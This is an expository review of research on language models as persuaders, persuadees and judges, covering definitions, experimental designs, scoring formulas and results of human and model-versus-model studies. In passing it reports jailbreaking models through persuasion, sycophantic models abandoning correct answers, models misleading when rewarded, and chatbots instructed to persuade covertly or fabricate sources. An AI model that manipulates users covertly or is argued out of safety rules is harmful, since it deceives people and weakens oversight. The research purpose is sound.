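# Language models as persuader, persuadee and judge in persuasion experiments

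## The three roles and the parts of a persuasion experiment

A persuasion experiment measures whether communication changes what someone thinks or does. Social scientists have run such experiments on people for decades, and in the last few years computer scientists have begun to run them with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model can play any of three roles: persuader, persuadee or judge. The persuader writes the arguments. The persuadee answers the same question before and after reading them, so that researchers can see whether its answer changes. The judge reads an exchange between others and grades how persuasive it was.

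Researchers study persuasion by models partly because of its effects on people. Rogiers, Noels and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, surveyed work on politics, marketing, public health, online commerce and charitable giving, and concluded that model-based systems had already matched human persuaders in these areas and sometimes beaten them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation among the risks that makers of the most capable models commit to assess. Models can also be the targets of persuasion. They bargain with other models and grade other models' work, and anyone who can talk a model out of a correct answer or a safety rule can do damage through it.

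### What counts as persuasion

Most researchers in the field start from the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe, who in a 2016 textbook defined persuasion as "a successful intentional effort at influencing another's mental state through communication" and added that the persuadee, the party being persuaded, must keep "some measure of freedom". In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, the philosopher Robin McKenna (2025) explains that a persuader must therefore change the listener's mind, do so intentionally, and change it in the direction they wanted. Worthington, in *What is Persuasion?*, illustrates the freedom condition with a roommate's textbook. Taking it is not persuasion, convincing her to lend it is, and threatening her with eviction unless she lends it is a borderline case.

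Several of these conditions are hard to apply to experiments on language models. The condition that persuasion must succeed is the easiest to handle. An experiment has to count failures as well as successes, so *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) defines persuasion as an intentional effort to influence and treats whether the effort worked as something to measure.

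Intent is harder, because philosophers disagree about whether language models have any. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) drops the requirement and counts as persuasion any process by which an AI system alters its users' beliefs. One of its examples is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who in 2022 became convinced through long conversations with the company's LaMDA model that it was sentient, although Google had no wish to convince him of this. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) describes a middle course, in which researchers look at what the behaviour depends on. If a model misleads people when instructions or rewards favour it and tells the truth otherwise, researchers can treat the behaviour as strategic without deciding whether the model intends anything. This is less of a problem in most experiments, because the experimenter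 supplies the goal in the model's instructions.

The same problem arises when the persuadee is a model, because it is unclear what "mental state" would mean for a model. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) avoids this problem by looking only at answers. The persuadee model answers a question, hears from a persuader with a different answer, and then answers again. Persuasion succeeds if the new answer matches the persuader's. This is easy to count, but it doesn't distinguish a model that found the argument good from one that simply went along with it. Models are prone to such sycophancy, a tendency to agree with whoever is talking to them regardless of the merits.

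Jones and Bergen divide persuasion in this wide sense into rational persuasion, which works openly through reason and evidence, and manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how the other party makes decisions. They treat deception as manipulation that works by inducing false beliefs. McKenna instead puts manipulation outside persuasion, on the ground that a manipulator bypasses the target's freedom. Jones and Bergen's usage suits experiments better because, as they note, a person or model told to change someone's opinion will probably use both means, and there is often no sharp border between them. McKenna's own examples support this. A historian who presents only the facts that flatter a favourite figure appears to be arguing soberly but is manipulating the reader. A film of a factory farm with hardly any narration gives its viewers reasons even though it states no argument. A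 rise in agreement during an experiment is therefore not enough to show whether rational persuasion or manipulation produced it.

### Persuader, persuadee, judge

The labels for the three roles come from *Must Read*, a survey by Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025), most of whom are at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. They posted it in May 2025 and revised it in March 2026. They reviewed more than 150 papers and, for each branch of the research, considered AI as persuader, persuadee and persuasion judge.

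Bozdag and colleagues use "persuader" for models that generate arguments or hold conversations to influence people or other AI systems, whether in advertising, health campaigns, negotiation or debate. Persuadees are models that people or other models try to influence. Much of the research on them concerns jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its safety rules, in this case through persuasion. Other research concerns models that abandon a correct answer when someone presses a false one on them. Persuasion judges are models that rate the strength of arguments, name the rhetorical techniques in a text, or flag manipulation. Bozdag and colleagues want judges to serve partly as research instruments and partly as safeguards, for instance in content moderation. They also imagine training all three together, so that the persuader learns to argue better, the persuadee learns to resist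 manipulation and the judge learns to tell good persuasion from bad.

Two of the three roles, persuader and persuadee, come from older work on persuasion. *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion* (Druckman, 2022) traces the standard approach in social science to Harold Lasswell in 1948 and William McGuire in 1969, who asked how the speaker, the message, the receiver and the channel each affect the outcome. The persuader is the speaker and the persuadee is the receiver, while the message and the channel are things the experimenter varies. That scheme has no judge, but the role has a much older precursor in Aristotle's *Rhetoric*. Aristotle divided speech-making into the speaker, the subject and the person addressed, and he recognized more than one kind of person addressed, a distinction that matters for the experiments below.

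### Taking an experiment apart

A persuasion experiment needs the same few parts whichever role the model has, and a reader who can identify them can usually tell what the result means.

The *claim* is what the persuader wants the persuadee to accept. It may be an opinion, a statement of fact or a proposal to do something. Dementaviciute and colleagues adapted nine published tests of persuasive models. The goals in these tests include getting the persuadee to accept a debatable opinion, adopt a false answer to an exam question or make a donation, and convincing a simulated person to eat less meat. A persuadee makes an error if it gives up a true answer for a false one, but not necessarily if it shifts on a debatable opinion.

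The *persuader* receives instructions, a limit on how many messages it may send, and sometimes a list of permitted tactics. A model may also refuse the task. Unless the experimenters record refusals separately, a refusal and a failed attempt both appear as zero persuasion, and the results don't distinguish the model's willingness to persuade from its skill.

The *persuadee*'s starting position limits how far it can move, since a person who already agrees almost completely can't agree much more. Druckman adds two other factors: how much effort people put into weighing a message, and whether they want an accurate opinion or the comfort of keeping the one they have.

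The *outcome measure* turns the exchange into a number. It can be the persuadee's own rating of agreement, an action such as a payment, a changed answer, or somebody else's assessment. These measures can give different results, so whether a message appears to succeed can depend on which one is used. Druckman describes work by Adam Levine and Reuben Kline on messages about the risks of climate change to health and food. The messages raised support for clean energy policies, but in a parallel experiment, messages of that type made people less likely to take actions such as joining a climate group.

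The final part is the *comparison condition*, which shows what would have happened without the persuasion. For example, *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) had models choose the better of two answers, then tried to argue them out of their choice. It also ran a control condition without the persuasion. Many choices flipped under persuasion but almost none did in the control, which makes it unlikely that the flips were just the models' ordinary inconsistency.

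A person or a language model can fill any of the three roles. A fixed rule can supply the score, as when a program checks whether the persuadee paid, and a fixed script can replace the persuader by sending everyone the same text. A trained scorer, usually a small model, can also supply the score, having learned from human ratings to score how persuasive a text is. Neither a rule nor a trained scorer can be the persuadee, because neither holds a position that could change. Many combinations are possible, and *LLM Persuasiveness Evaluation*, a 2026 review, found 30 fully automated methods in 27 papers. The table gives the main designs.

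| Persuader | Persuadee | What supplies the score | Question the design answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Person | The person's ratings or actions | How far does the model move people? |
| Person | Person | The person's ratings or actions | How does a human persuader compare with the model? |
| Model | Model under study | The persuadee's ratings or answers | How effective is one model, and how susceptible is the other? |
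| Person or fixed script | Model under study | The persuadee's answers before and after | How susceptible is the model to these arguments? |
| Model | Model playing a person | The simulated person's ratings | How would people react, if the simulation is accurate? |
| Several models in turn | One fixed model | The persuadee's ratings, or a fixed rule | Which persuader moves this one persuadee furthest? |
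| Model | None | Trained scorer | How persuasive would people like the original raters find the text? |
| Person or model | None needed | Model judge and human judges side by side | Does the model rate persuasiveness as people do? |
| Person or model | An opponent who argues back | Fixed rule | Who wins under the formal rules of argument? |
| Two models on opposite sides | Deciding judge, a person or a model | The verdict, next to the correct answer | Do the arguments lead the judge to the truth? |

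### Different jobs under one label

The word "persuadee" covers three different uses of a model. Suppose one model tries to convince another that zoos should close. A researcher may run this conversation to learn about the second model, for example whether it gives in too easily. The result is then a fact about that model and needs no further justification. Another researcher may run the same conversation because recruiting people is slow and expensive, or because the persuasion is too harmful to try on them. The second model is then a simulated persuadee, and the result is a prediction about people that somebody has to check against people. A third researcher may want to compare ten persuaders and use the same persuadee for all of them, as a measuring instrument. Dementaviciute and colleagues did this when they ran fifteen models through their nine tests, keeping the persuadee and the judge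 the same in every test that used one.

A model persuadee used as an instrument to compare persuaders does not have to resemble a person, but it has to be unbiased between them. It may not be, since one persuader can score highest because its style happens to suit that persuadee. Bozdag and colleagues warn that automated tests may capture persuasion between models instead of effects on humans, which makes the reasoning circular if the conclusion is about humans. Researchers can easily confuse one use of a model persuadee with another because the transcripts look the same.

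"Judge" is ambiguous in a different way, which Aristotle had already noticed. He wrote that some hearers make decisions, as a member of an assembly does about the future and a juryman does about the past, while others are observers who "merely decide on the orator's skill". A persuasion judge is an observer who scores the exchange from outside it. A deciding judge resembles the juryman, because the arguments are addressed to it and aim to win its verdict. Bozdag and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Julian Michael and co-workers in which two expert models argued for answers to a reading-comprehension question before a non-expert human judge. That human was a persuadee, and the experiment tested whether the debate led to the right answer.

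A model can also change roles during an experiment. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, the models first judged two answers, then became persuadees when somebody argued with them about the verdict.

The difference matters because an observer's score is an opinion about persuasiveness and may not match the verdict, which is an outcome. For human raters, Druckman quotes a 2018 finding by O'Keefe that asking people how persuasive messages seem is "no more informative about relative actual persuasiveness than flipping a coin".

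Outside judges can also disagree with each other. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) reports on debates among 22 kinds of human and model debaters, held on a platform that tracked each side's commitments and picked a winner by formal rules. People also compared the dialogues in pairs, making 9,702 judgements. The nine model configurations took the top places in the ranking based on people's judgements but dropped substantially in the rule-based ranking. Both rankings come from observers, and neither measures whether a debater changed anyone's mind.

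### One dialogue, three measurements

An invented example shows how the roles produce different numbers from the same material. The claim is that a city should make its buses free. Ana, who drives to work, rates her agreement at 40 on a scale from 0 to 100. A model instructed to argue for the claim tells her that free buses would mean fewer cars in her way. She objects that somebody has to pay for them. The model replies that collecting fares costs money too, and asks how long she usually sits behind a bus while passengers look for change. Ana laughs, says it is longer than she would like, and then rates her agreement at 55.

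A pre/post design measures agreement before and after and takes the difference, which here is 15. On a percentage scale, the unit is the *percentage point*. A move from 40 to 55 per cent is a rise of 15 percentage points but 37.5 per cent of the starting value, and careless writers confuse the two. Experimenters also use percentage points for the share of a group that supports a policy. Some tests between models also divide the shift by the largest shift possible, which in Ana's case was 60.

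The arguments may not account for all 15 points. Ana also spent several minutes thinking about buses, enjoyed the chat, and may have wanted to please the researchers. An *active control* accounts for some of these other influences. Other participants talk with the same model for the same length of time about an unrelated subject, such as cooking, and then answer the same questions about buses. This comparison requires groups rather than one person, so suppose that 15 points is the average rise in a large group, that participants were randomly assigned to talk about buses or cooking, and that agreement in the cooking group rose by an average of 3 points. The model's effectiveness as a persuader, on this claim and with these people, is then 12 percentage points.

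If a second model takes Ana's place, it might also start at 40, hear the same case for free buses, and end at 70. If the study is about this second model, the 30-point shift measures its susceptibility. If the model is used to predict how far the human group would move, its prediction is twice the shift that group showed. If the model is used as a fixed instrument for comparing persuaders, the shift means little until another persuader has argued the same claim to the same model.

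A third model acts as the judge. It reads Ana's transcript and rates the persuader 3 out of 10, noting that the persuader offered no figures and never answered her question about who pays. It gives 9 to another transcript, full of studies and careful replies, whose reader moved by 2 points. The judge may be right about the quality of the arguments, but using its scores to predict changes of mind would put the two conversations in the wrong order.

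When there are more than two cases, researchers usually measure how well two orderings match with *rank correlation*, or Spearman's rho. It ranges from 1 for identical orders through 0 for no relation to −1 for exact reversal. When there are no ties, rho = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items ranked and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Suppose two tests rank five models the same way, except that the top two models trade places and so do the bottom two. Then d is 1 for every model but the middle one, where it is 0, so Σd² is 4 and rho is 0.8. Rho is unreliable for small sets. Dementaviciute and colleagues put the standard error at about 0.27 for fifteen models when the true correlation is near zero, so a modest rho from a handful of models is weak evidence.

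*Cohen's kappa* compares how often two raters assign the same category with how often they would do so by chance: kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance). Suppose two judges label 100 dialogues persuasive or unpersuasive and agree on 80. If each judge calls half of the dialogues persuasive, they would agree on 50 by chance, so kappa is 0.6. But if each calls 90 of them persuasive, they would agree on 82 by chance, and kappa is slightly below zero.

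In *MA²P* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and two master's students in computer science compared pairs of persuasive dialogues and marked the second of each pair as better, comparable or worse. The weighted kappa, a version of kappa that can penalise a disagreement between "better" and "worse" more heavily than one between adjacent ratings, was 0.549, which counts as moderate agreement. This figure measures agreement between observers, and with only two human raters from one field, it is weak evidence of how a wider public would have marked the same dialogues.

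## The model as persuader of people

Researchers can measure how persuasive a model is by having it argue with people and checking whether they change their minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 persuadees. They compared leading models with ordinary people, champion debaters and professional canvassers. The models were more persuasive than every group, and humans were equally persuasive only when the researchers forced the model to write as briefly and as slowly as humans did.

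### From two ratings to an effect

In the first three experiments, each persuadee came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and first rated a British policy proposal on three scales from 0 to 100. The average was the starting attitude. Software then randomly assigned the person to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a control conversation. A turn was one typed message from each side, and the persuadee could stop after two turns or continue for up to ten. The median conversation took six turns and 14 minutes. Nobody told the persuadees whether their partner was human. At the end, they answered the same three questions again.

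People in the control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral subject. As in the free bus example, a persuader's effect is the average change in its group minus the average change in the control group.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated this with a regression that predicts each person's final attitude from their starting attitude, the issue and the group. It also allows for differences between individual persuaders and for people who took part more than once.

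With random assignment, the people in each group differ only by chance, and in large groups such differences are small. If persuadees chose their own partners, those who picked the chatbot might be younger or more open to changing their minds, which would make the chatbot look more persuasive than it is.

The active control accounts for changes that would have happened anyway, such as regression to the mean, in which people who give an unusually high rating the first time tend to give a more ordinary one the second time. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) was at particular risk of this because it kept only people who rated their belief in a conspiracy theory at 50 or more out of 100. Belief in such a group would probably fall a little even if nobody argued with them, so the control group also talked with a model, but about subjects such as cats and dogs. This kind of control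 can't rule out politeness, however. A persuadee who has just heard 14 minutes of argument may change a rating to please the researchers, while someone who has been chatting about cats has no reason to.

Random assignment also can't show which part of a conversation changed someone's belief. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, point out that every persuadee gets a different conversation. In a well-known 2024 experiment on conspiracy beliefs, a one-paragraph prompt led the chatbot to write 1.4 million words. Such an experiment measures the effect of a model with a particular prompt, and researchers have to change one feature at a time to find out why it worked. Two ratings also don't show when the belief changed, so *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026)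 had people report their beliefs repeatedly during the conversation.

### The single-message experiments

Earlier experiments mostly used a single written message. In April 2024 Esin Durmus and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, which covered 56 claims on subjects where few people have fixed views, such as ethical rules for space exploration. People rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words written by a model or a person, and rated the claim again. The argument's score was the difference between the two ratings.

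The human arguments scored highest, but their lead over those of Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, was not statistically significant. Newer generations of models scored higher than older ones. Each model wrote arguments from four different prompts, and the most effective prompt allowed it to make up facts and sources.

As a control, Durmus and colleagues had people read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water. Ratings barely changed. This shows that people don't change their ratings after reading just any argument, but it is a weaker check than a neutral conversation, because nobody's view of the freezing point was likely to drift. It is unknown how far ratings on debatable claims would have drifted without an argument. The scale was also coarse, and most participants either kept their rating or raised it by one point. The human writers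 were not experts and had no chance to answer a reader's objections.

### Laypeople, debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues tried to give the humans a better chance by recruiting persuaders of increasing skill, offering prizes of up to £1,000 to the best in most groups, and letting the debaters choose the policy proposals for everyone. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers told the models to persuade by providing information, which had worked best in earlier research.

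The table gives each group's effect compared with the control conversation, and the AI's lead over that group, in points on the 0–100 scale. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Human persuaders | Number | Background and preparation | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | Prolific workers without preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | Top performers from a four-round tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
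| Elite debaters | 56 | Semi-finalists or better at major international competitions, with about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | The same debaters after two 4-hour coaching sessions | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A median of about 10,000 conversations over their careers | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

Skill and preparation helped the humans. The debaters, who included four world champions, moved people nearly twice as far as the random laypeople did. But even the most persuasive individual in the first two experiments moved people by an estimated 9.9 points, against 13.9 for the AI. The AI also converted more opponents, with 48 per cent of persuadees who began against a proposal supporting it after the conversation, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the human groups.

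### Coaching the debaters and slowing the model

After the first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues invited the debaters back and gave them a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the persuadee, and see what the AI would have written at any point in an old transcript. The debaters wrote longer messages afterwards and made more factual claims, but their effect rose by only 1.0 point, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5. The AI's lead fell from 6.0 points to 4.1. The 6.0 uses only the AI conversations from the first experiment, while the 4.6 in the table uses those from all three. The lead shrank by more than the debaters improved, so part of the narrowing seems to come from a slightly weaker AI result in the second experiment.

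The researchers then tried handicapping the AI. Elite debaters had averaged 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds to write each one. The AI averaged 294 words and answered in under a second. In the constrained condition, software delayed the AI's replies to human speed and the prompt asked for human-length messages. Models follow word limits only loosely, so each day the researchers reset the target:

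next target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average length, p is the share of the planned conversations already finished, and M is the model's average length so far. Suppose E is 51 words and the model has averaged 60 words over the first 40 per cent of conversations. The next target is then (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words, which would bring the final average back to 51.

The constrained AI did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The unconstrained AI beat the constrained one by 4.2 points.

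The 4.2-point difference is more useful for explaining why AI wins. A debater and a model differ in knowledge, style, patience and typing speed, so a contest between them can't show which of these matters. Because the two AI conditions used the same models and issues, random assignment lets the researchers attribute the difference to the constraint. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage comes from its throughput, meaning the amount of text it can produce in the time available, and specifically from the number of factual claims in that text.

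The first part of this explanation has better support than the second. The constraint simultaneously shortened replies, made people wait longer for them, and cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Persuadees' ratings suggest that information mattered. Their scores for argument strength and for how much they had learned fell by nearly 12 points, about twice as much as their scores for enjoyment and for feeling understood. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims also explained 89 per cent of the variation in effect. But the number of claims was not randomly assigned, and persuaders who make many claims may differ in other ways.

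The debaters' figures also suggest that the number of claims is not the whole explanation. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, an increase of 54 per cent, which implies that the debaters went from about 3 claims to fewer than 5. The constrained AI made about 12 and still only tied with them. The debaters must have compensated in some other way, perhaps by choosing better arguments or sounding more human.

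Costello and colleagues tested a similar explanation on conspiracy beliefs by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. Roughly halving the length of the AI's replies didn't weaken the effect, and neither did replacing the conversation with a single message written for that person. Telling the model to persuade without facts or evidence did weaken it substantially. At least for these beliefs, relevant evidence mattered more than the amount of text. The two sets of results are compatible, because halving the replies is much milder than cutting them to less than a fifth. Participants had also explained in advance why they believed the theory, so even a short reply could address their reasons directly.

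Neither experiment shows that people weighed the evidence well. In the Hackenburg experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. Persuadees' sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that persuader's claims that were false.

### Donations and later follow-up

People can change a rating without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 each tried to persuade people to give the charity some or all of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. More people gave after talking to the AI, and those who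 gave donated more. The result may not carry over to larger or regular donations, because the sum was small and participants had only just received it.

Most experiments on persuasive models measure the outcome only in the same session. In a later version of their 2024 survey, Noels, Rogiers and colleagues describe longer follow-ups as rare, and the few they found mostly ran for one or two months. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their persuadees again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments re-rated their attitudes 5 to 10 months after the conversation. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen by about 85 per cent, from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's remaining effect is evidence against the idea that persuadees were only being polite, since few people would keep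 giving polite answers months later. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

### Why a meta-analysis found no difference

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, reached a result that appears to contradict these experiments. A meta-analysis pools the results of separate studies. They found seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that directly compared models with human persuaders, and took 12 estimates from them. The studies used different scales, so the researchers converted each estimate to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores, with a small correction for sample size:

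g = (model average − human average) / pooled standard deviation × (1 − 3 / (4N − 9))

N is the total number of participants in the two groups. The pooled g was 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093. If attitudes on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25 points, a g of 0.02 would be a half-point lead for the models. On the same assumption, the AI's 8.2-point lead over random laypeople would be a g of about 0.33.

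The results differ widely between studies. Hölbling and colleagues report an I² of 76 per cent, which is the share of the variation between estimates that sampling error does not explain. Models did better than humans in some settings and worse in others, and these differences average out to roughly 0.02.

The models were also much older. The search ended in May 2025, and 5 of the 12 estimates came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. The newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

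Format probably matters as well. Seven of the estimates came from single messages, most of them under 200 words. A short message limits how much a model can use its throughput, as the constrained condition did, and in both cases models and humans were about equally persuasive. No experiment has tested this link directly, but it would explain why the same kind of model can match humans in one design and be much more persuasive than them in another.

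The studies also differed in the human persuasion they compared models with. Hackenburg's human persuaders had to type every message during the conversation. They couldn't paste in prepared text, and they couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. Several of the older studies used finished material instead. Noels and colleagues describe one that compared GPT-3's vaccination messages with official ones from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, another that used real propaganda articles, and a third that compared chatbots with campaign videos. A model may therefore beat professionals in live chat even if it is no more persuasive than the messages they produce in advance.

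Hölbling and colleagues tried to identify statistically what caused the variation between studies. Language model, format and subject each explained little alone, but together they accounted for 82 per cent of it. The researchers warn that this may be overfitting, in which a statistical model has so many adjustable parts that it fits chance patterns in a small dataset. They have good reason to worry, because 12 estimates can hardly separate the effect of the language model from that of the format when every GPT-3 estimate came from a single message and every Claude estimate came from a conversation.

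*AutoSynthesis* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) later gave the same question to an automated system of AI agents, which found a g of 0.143 from eight studies. This doesn't show that models had become more persuasive, because the system accepted a wider range of comparison messages, missed two of the original seven studies and included one that measured which messages people preferred instead of whether the messages persuaded them.

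### Outside the paid conversation

In the standard design, researchers pay people to have a persuasive conversation, so one is guaranteed to take place. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens without that guarantee in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot service and had 3,160 people use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

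The secret persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. At the end of the study, a single openly persuasive conversation shifted another group's attitudes by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a question about a payment of $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points in support.

The secret persuasion had less effect than the open conversation partly because the subject seldom came up, and 40 per cent of the group never saw it mentioned. But dividing the effect by the share of people the persuasion reached raises it only to 0.068. The secret arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation, which fits the throughput explanation. Timing matters too, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while much of the secret persuasion had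 happened days or weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, the effect was 0.099, although Velez and colleagues caution that this group was not random.

A single session also can't show how trust develops. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people advice on five reasoning questions in a row. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they followed a reliable model 67 per cent of the time and an always-wrong one 21 per cent. Without feedback, they followed the always-wrong model 48 per cent of the time and the reliable one 38 per cent. In a separate experiment with feedback, people relied more on model advisers (83 per cent) than on human ones (65 per cent). *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized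 Humans, and Why* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat human persuaders in live quiz conversations but became less persuasive as the quiz went on.

All these experiments used text, and people may respond differently to a voice or a face. Hackenburg's persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to, unlike a friend or a family doctor.

Informed consent creates another difficulty, because telling people about the persuasion can change the result. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had GPT-5.6 argue for policies with 1,500 British adults. Support rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no notice, by 13.1 among those who saw a label saying the content was AI-generated, and by only 6.3 among those who also read the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its purpose. The label probably made no difference because nearly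 everyone had already realised they were talking to an AI. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning before the conversation gave some protection. By contrast, Costello and colleagues told some participants that the AI would try to change their minds and found no reduction in its effect on conspiracy beliefs. Their result may differ from Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's because the latter presented their chatbot as part of a campaign and revealed that it was concealing its purpose.

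Researchers who need to hide the purpose of an experiment usually explain it afterwards. Jones and colleagues used a consent form that warned of some deception and promised a full explanation at the end. Wardle and colleagues doubt that such explanations are always enough, because a long conversation that adapts to the person may strengthen a false belief in ways a short correction doesn't undo. They also condemn an experiment in which researchers used chatbots to persuade members of the Reddit forum r/changemyview without their consent. Durmus and colleagues rule out running a realistic disinformation campaign as a test because it could cause harm. Experiments on people therefore test mild forms of deception, such as arguing for a wrong quiz answer, and leave the most harmful manipulation unmeasured.

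Cost limits how often anyone can repeat these experiments. Paying persuadees for their conversation time would come to roughly £50,000 at Hackenburg's rate of about £12 an hour, not including prizes, surveys or canvassers at £140 an hour. The last conversations took place in May 2026, and the newest OpenAI model among the persuaders was GPT-5.4. By the end of July, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr were using GPT-5.6, and anyone who wanted to compare GPT-5.6 with the same canvassers would have had to hire them again.

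## Models persuading models: one test for both roles

Replacing the human persuadee with a second model makes persuasion experiments much cheaper to repeat. The same conversation then shows both how well one model persuades and how easily the other gives way. In *Persuade Me if You Can*, Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025) built an automated test that works this way. They posted the paper two months before their survey of the three roles and presented a revised version at a conference on AI agents in May 2026.

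The test relies on the persuadee's ratings of how much it agrees. Asking a model to pick the more persuasive argument would have been simpler, but the models Bozdag and colleagues tried did little better than chance at this. The results describe how models influence each other, and showing whether people would react the same way requires separate evidence.

### How a conversation runs

The persuadee speaks first, and the two models then alternate.

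1. The persuadee reads the claim, writes a message giving its view, and rates its agreement from 1 (completely oppose) through 3 (neutral) to 5 (completely support).
2. The persuader argues for the claim, whatever its own opinion.
3. The persuadee replies and gives a new rating. If the rating is 5, the arguing stops, because the persuadee's agreement can't rise any further.
4. Otherwise the persuader tries again, up to its limit.
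5. After the last argument, or after an early stop, a prompt tells the persuadee that the conversation is over, restates the claim, and asks for a final message and rating.

The short version allows the persuader one argument and the long version up to four. The persuader sees the persuadee's messages but not its ratings. The persuadee sees its own earlier ratings, which could make it more reluctant to contradict them. The researchers instruct it to be reasonable about accepting or rejecting the claim. For each claim, they recorded a persuadee's opening message and rating once and reused them with every persuader, so that all persuaders had the same start.

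The test uses two sets of claims. The first has 961 debatable opinions from Anthropic's 2024 experiment and a collection of arguments on debate websites. About a third concern government and public policy. The second has 817 false answers from TruthfulQA, a list of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. For example, when the question is what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, the persuader has to defend the answer that watermelons grow in your stomach. Bozdag and colleagues included false answers because models are more easily persuaded on opinions, so testing only opinions could make persuaders look better than they are.

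Five models from 2024 played both roles: Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B from Meta, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from OpenAI, and Claude 3 Haiku from Anthropic. Each tried to persuade all five, including a copy of itself, which makes 25 pairings. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus acted only as persuaders, and only in the short version. Fewer than 4 per cent of conversations on opinions and fewer than 1 per cent of those on false answers failed because a model refused the task or answered in the wrong format.

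### Turning two ratings into one score

The score compares the opening rating, s₀, with the final rating, sₜ, and ignores the ratings in between. Bozdag and colleagues call it the normalised change in agreement (NCA):

NCA = (sₜ − s₀) / (5 − s₀) if agreement rises or stays the same and s₀ is below 5

NCA = (sₜ − s₀) / (s₀ − 1) otherwise

The result always lies between −1 and 1. A negative score means that the attempt backfired and left the persuadee more opposed than before.

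| Opening rating | Final rating | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | (4 − 2) / (5 − 2) | 0.67 |
| 4 | 2 | (2 − 4) / (4 − 1) | −0.67 |
| 4 | 5 | (5 − 4) / (5 − 4) | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4 | (4 − 5) / (5 − 1) | −0.25 |

A move from 4 to 5 gets the highest possible score, which is odd because the persuadee already supported the claim and moved only one step. A move from 2 to 4 scores only 0.67, even though it turns an opponent into a supporter. The formula also weights the same step differently in each direction, since moving from 4 to 5 adds 1.0 while moving from 5 to 4 subtracts only 0.25.

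Bozdag and colleagues divide each change in a persuadee's score by the largest change possible in that direction, because a persuadee that starts at 2 can gain three points and one that starts at 4 can gain only one. They also count strengthening an existing view as persuasion, in line with older definitions from communication research. These choices are reasonable, but they mean you can't tell from an average score whether a persuader won over opponents or made supporters more enthusiastic.

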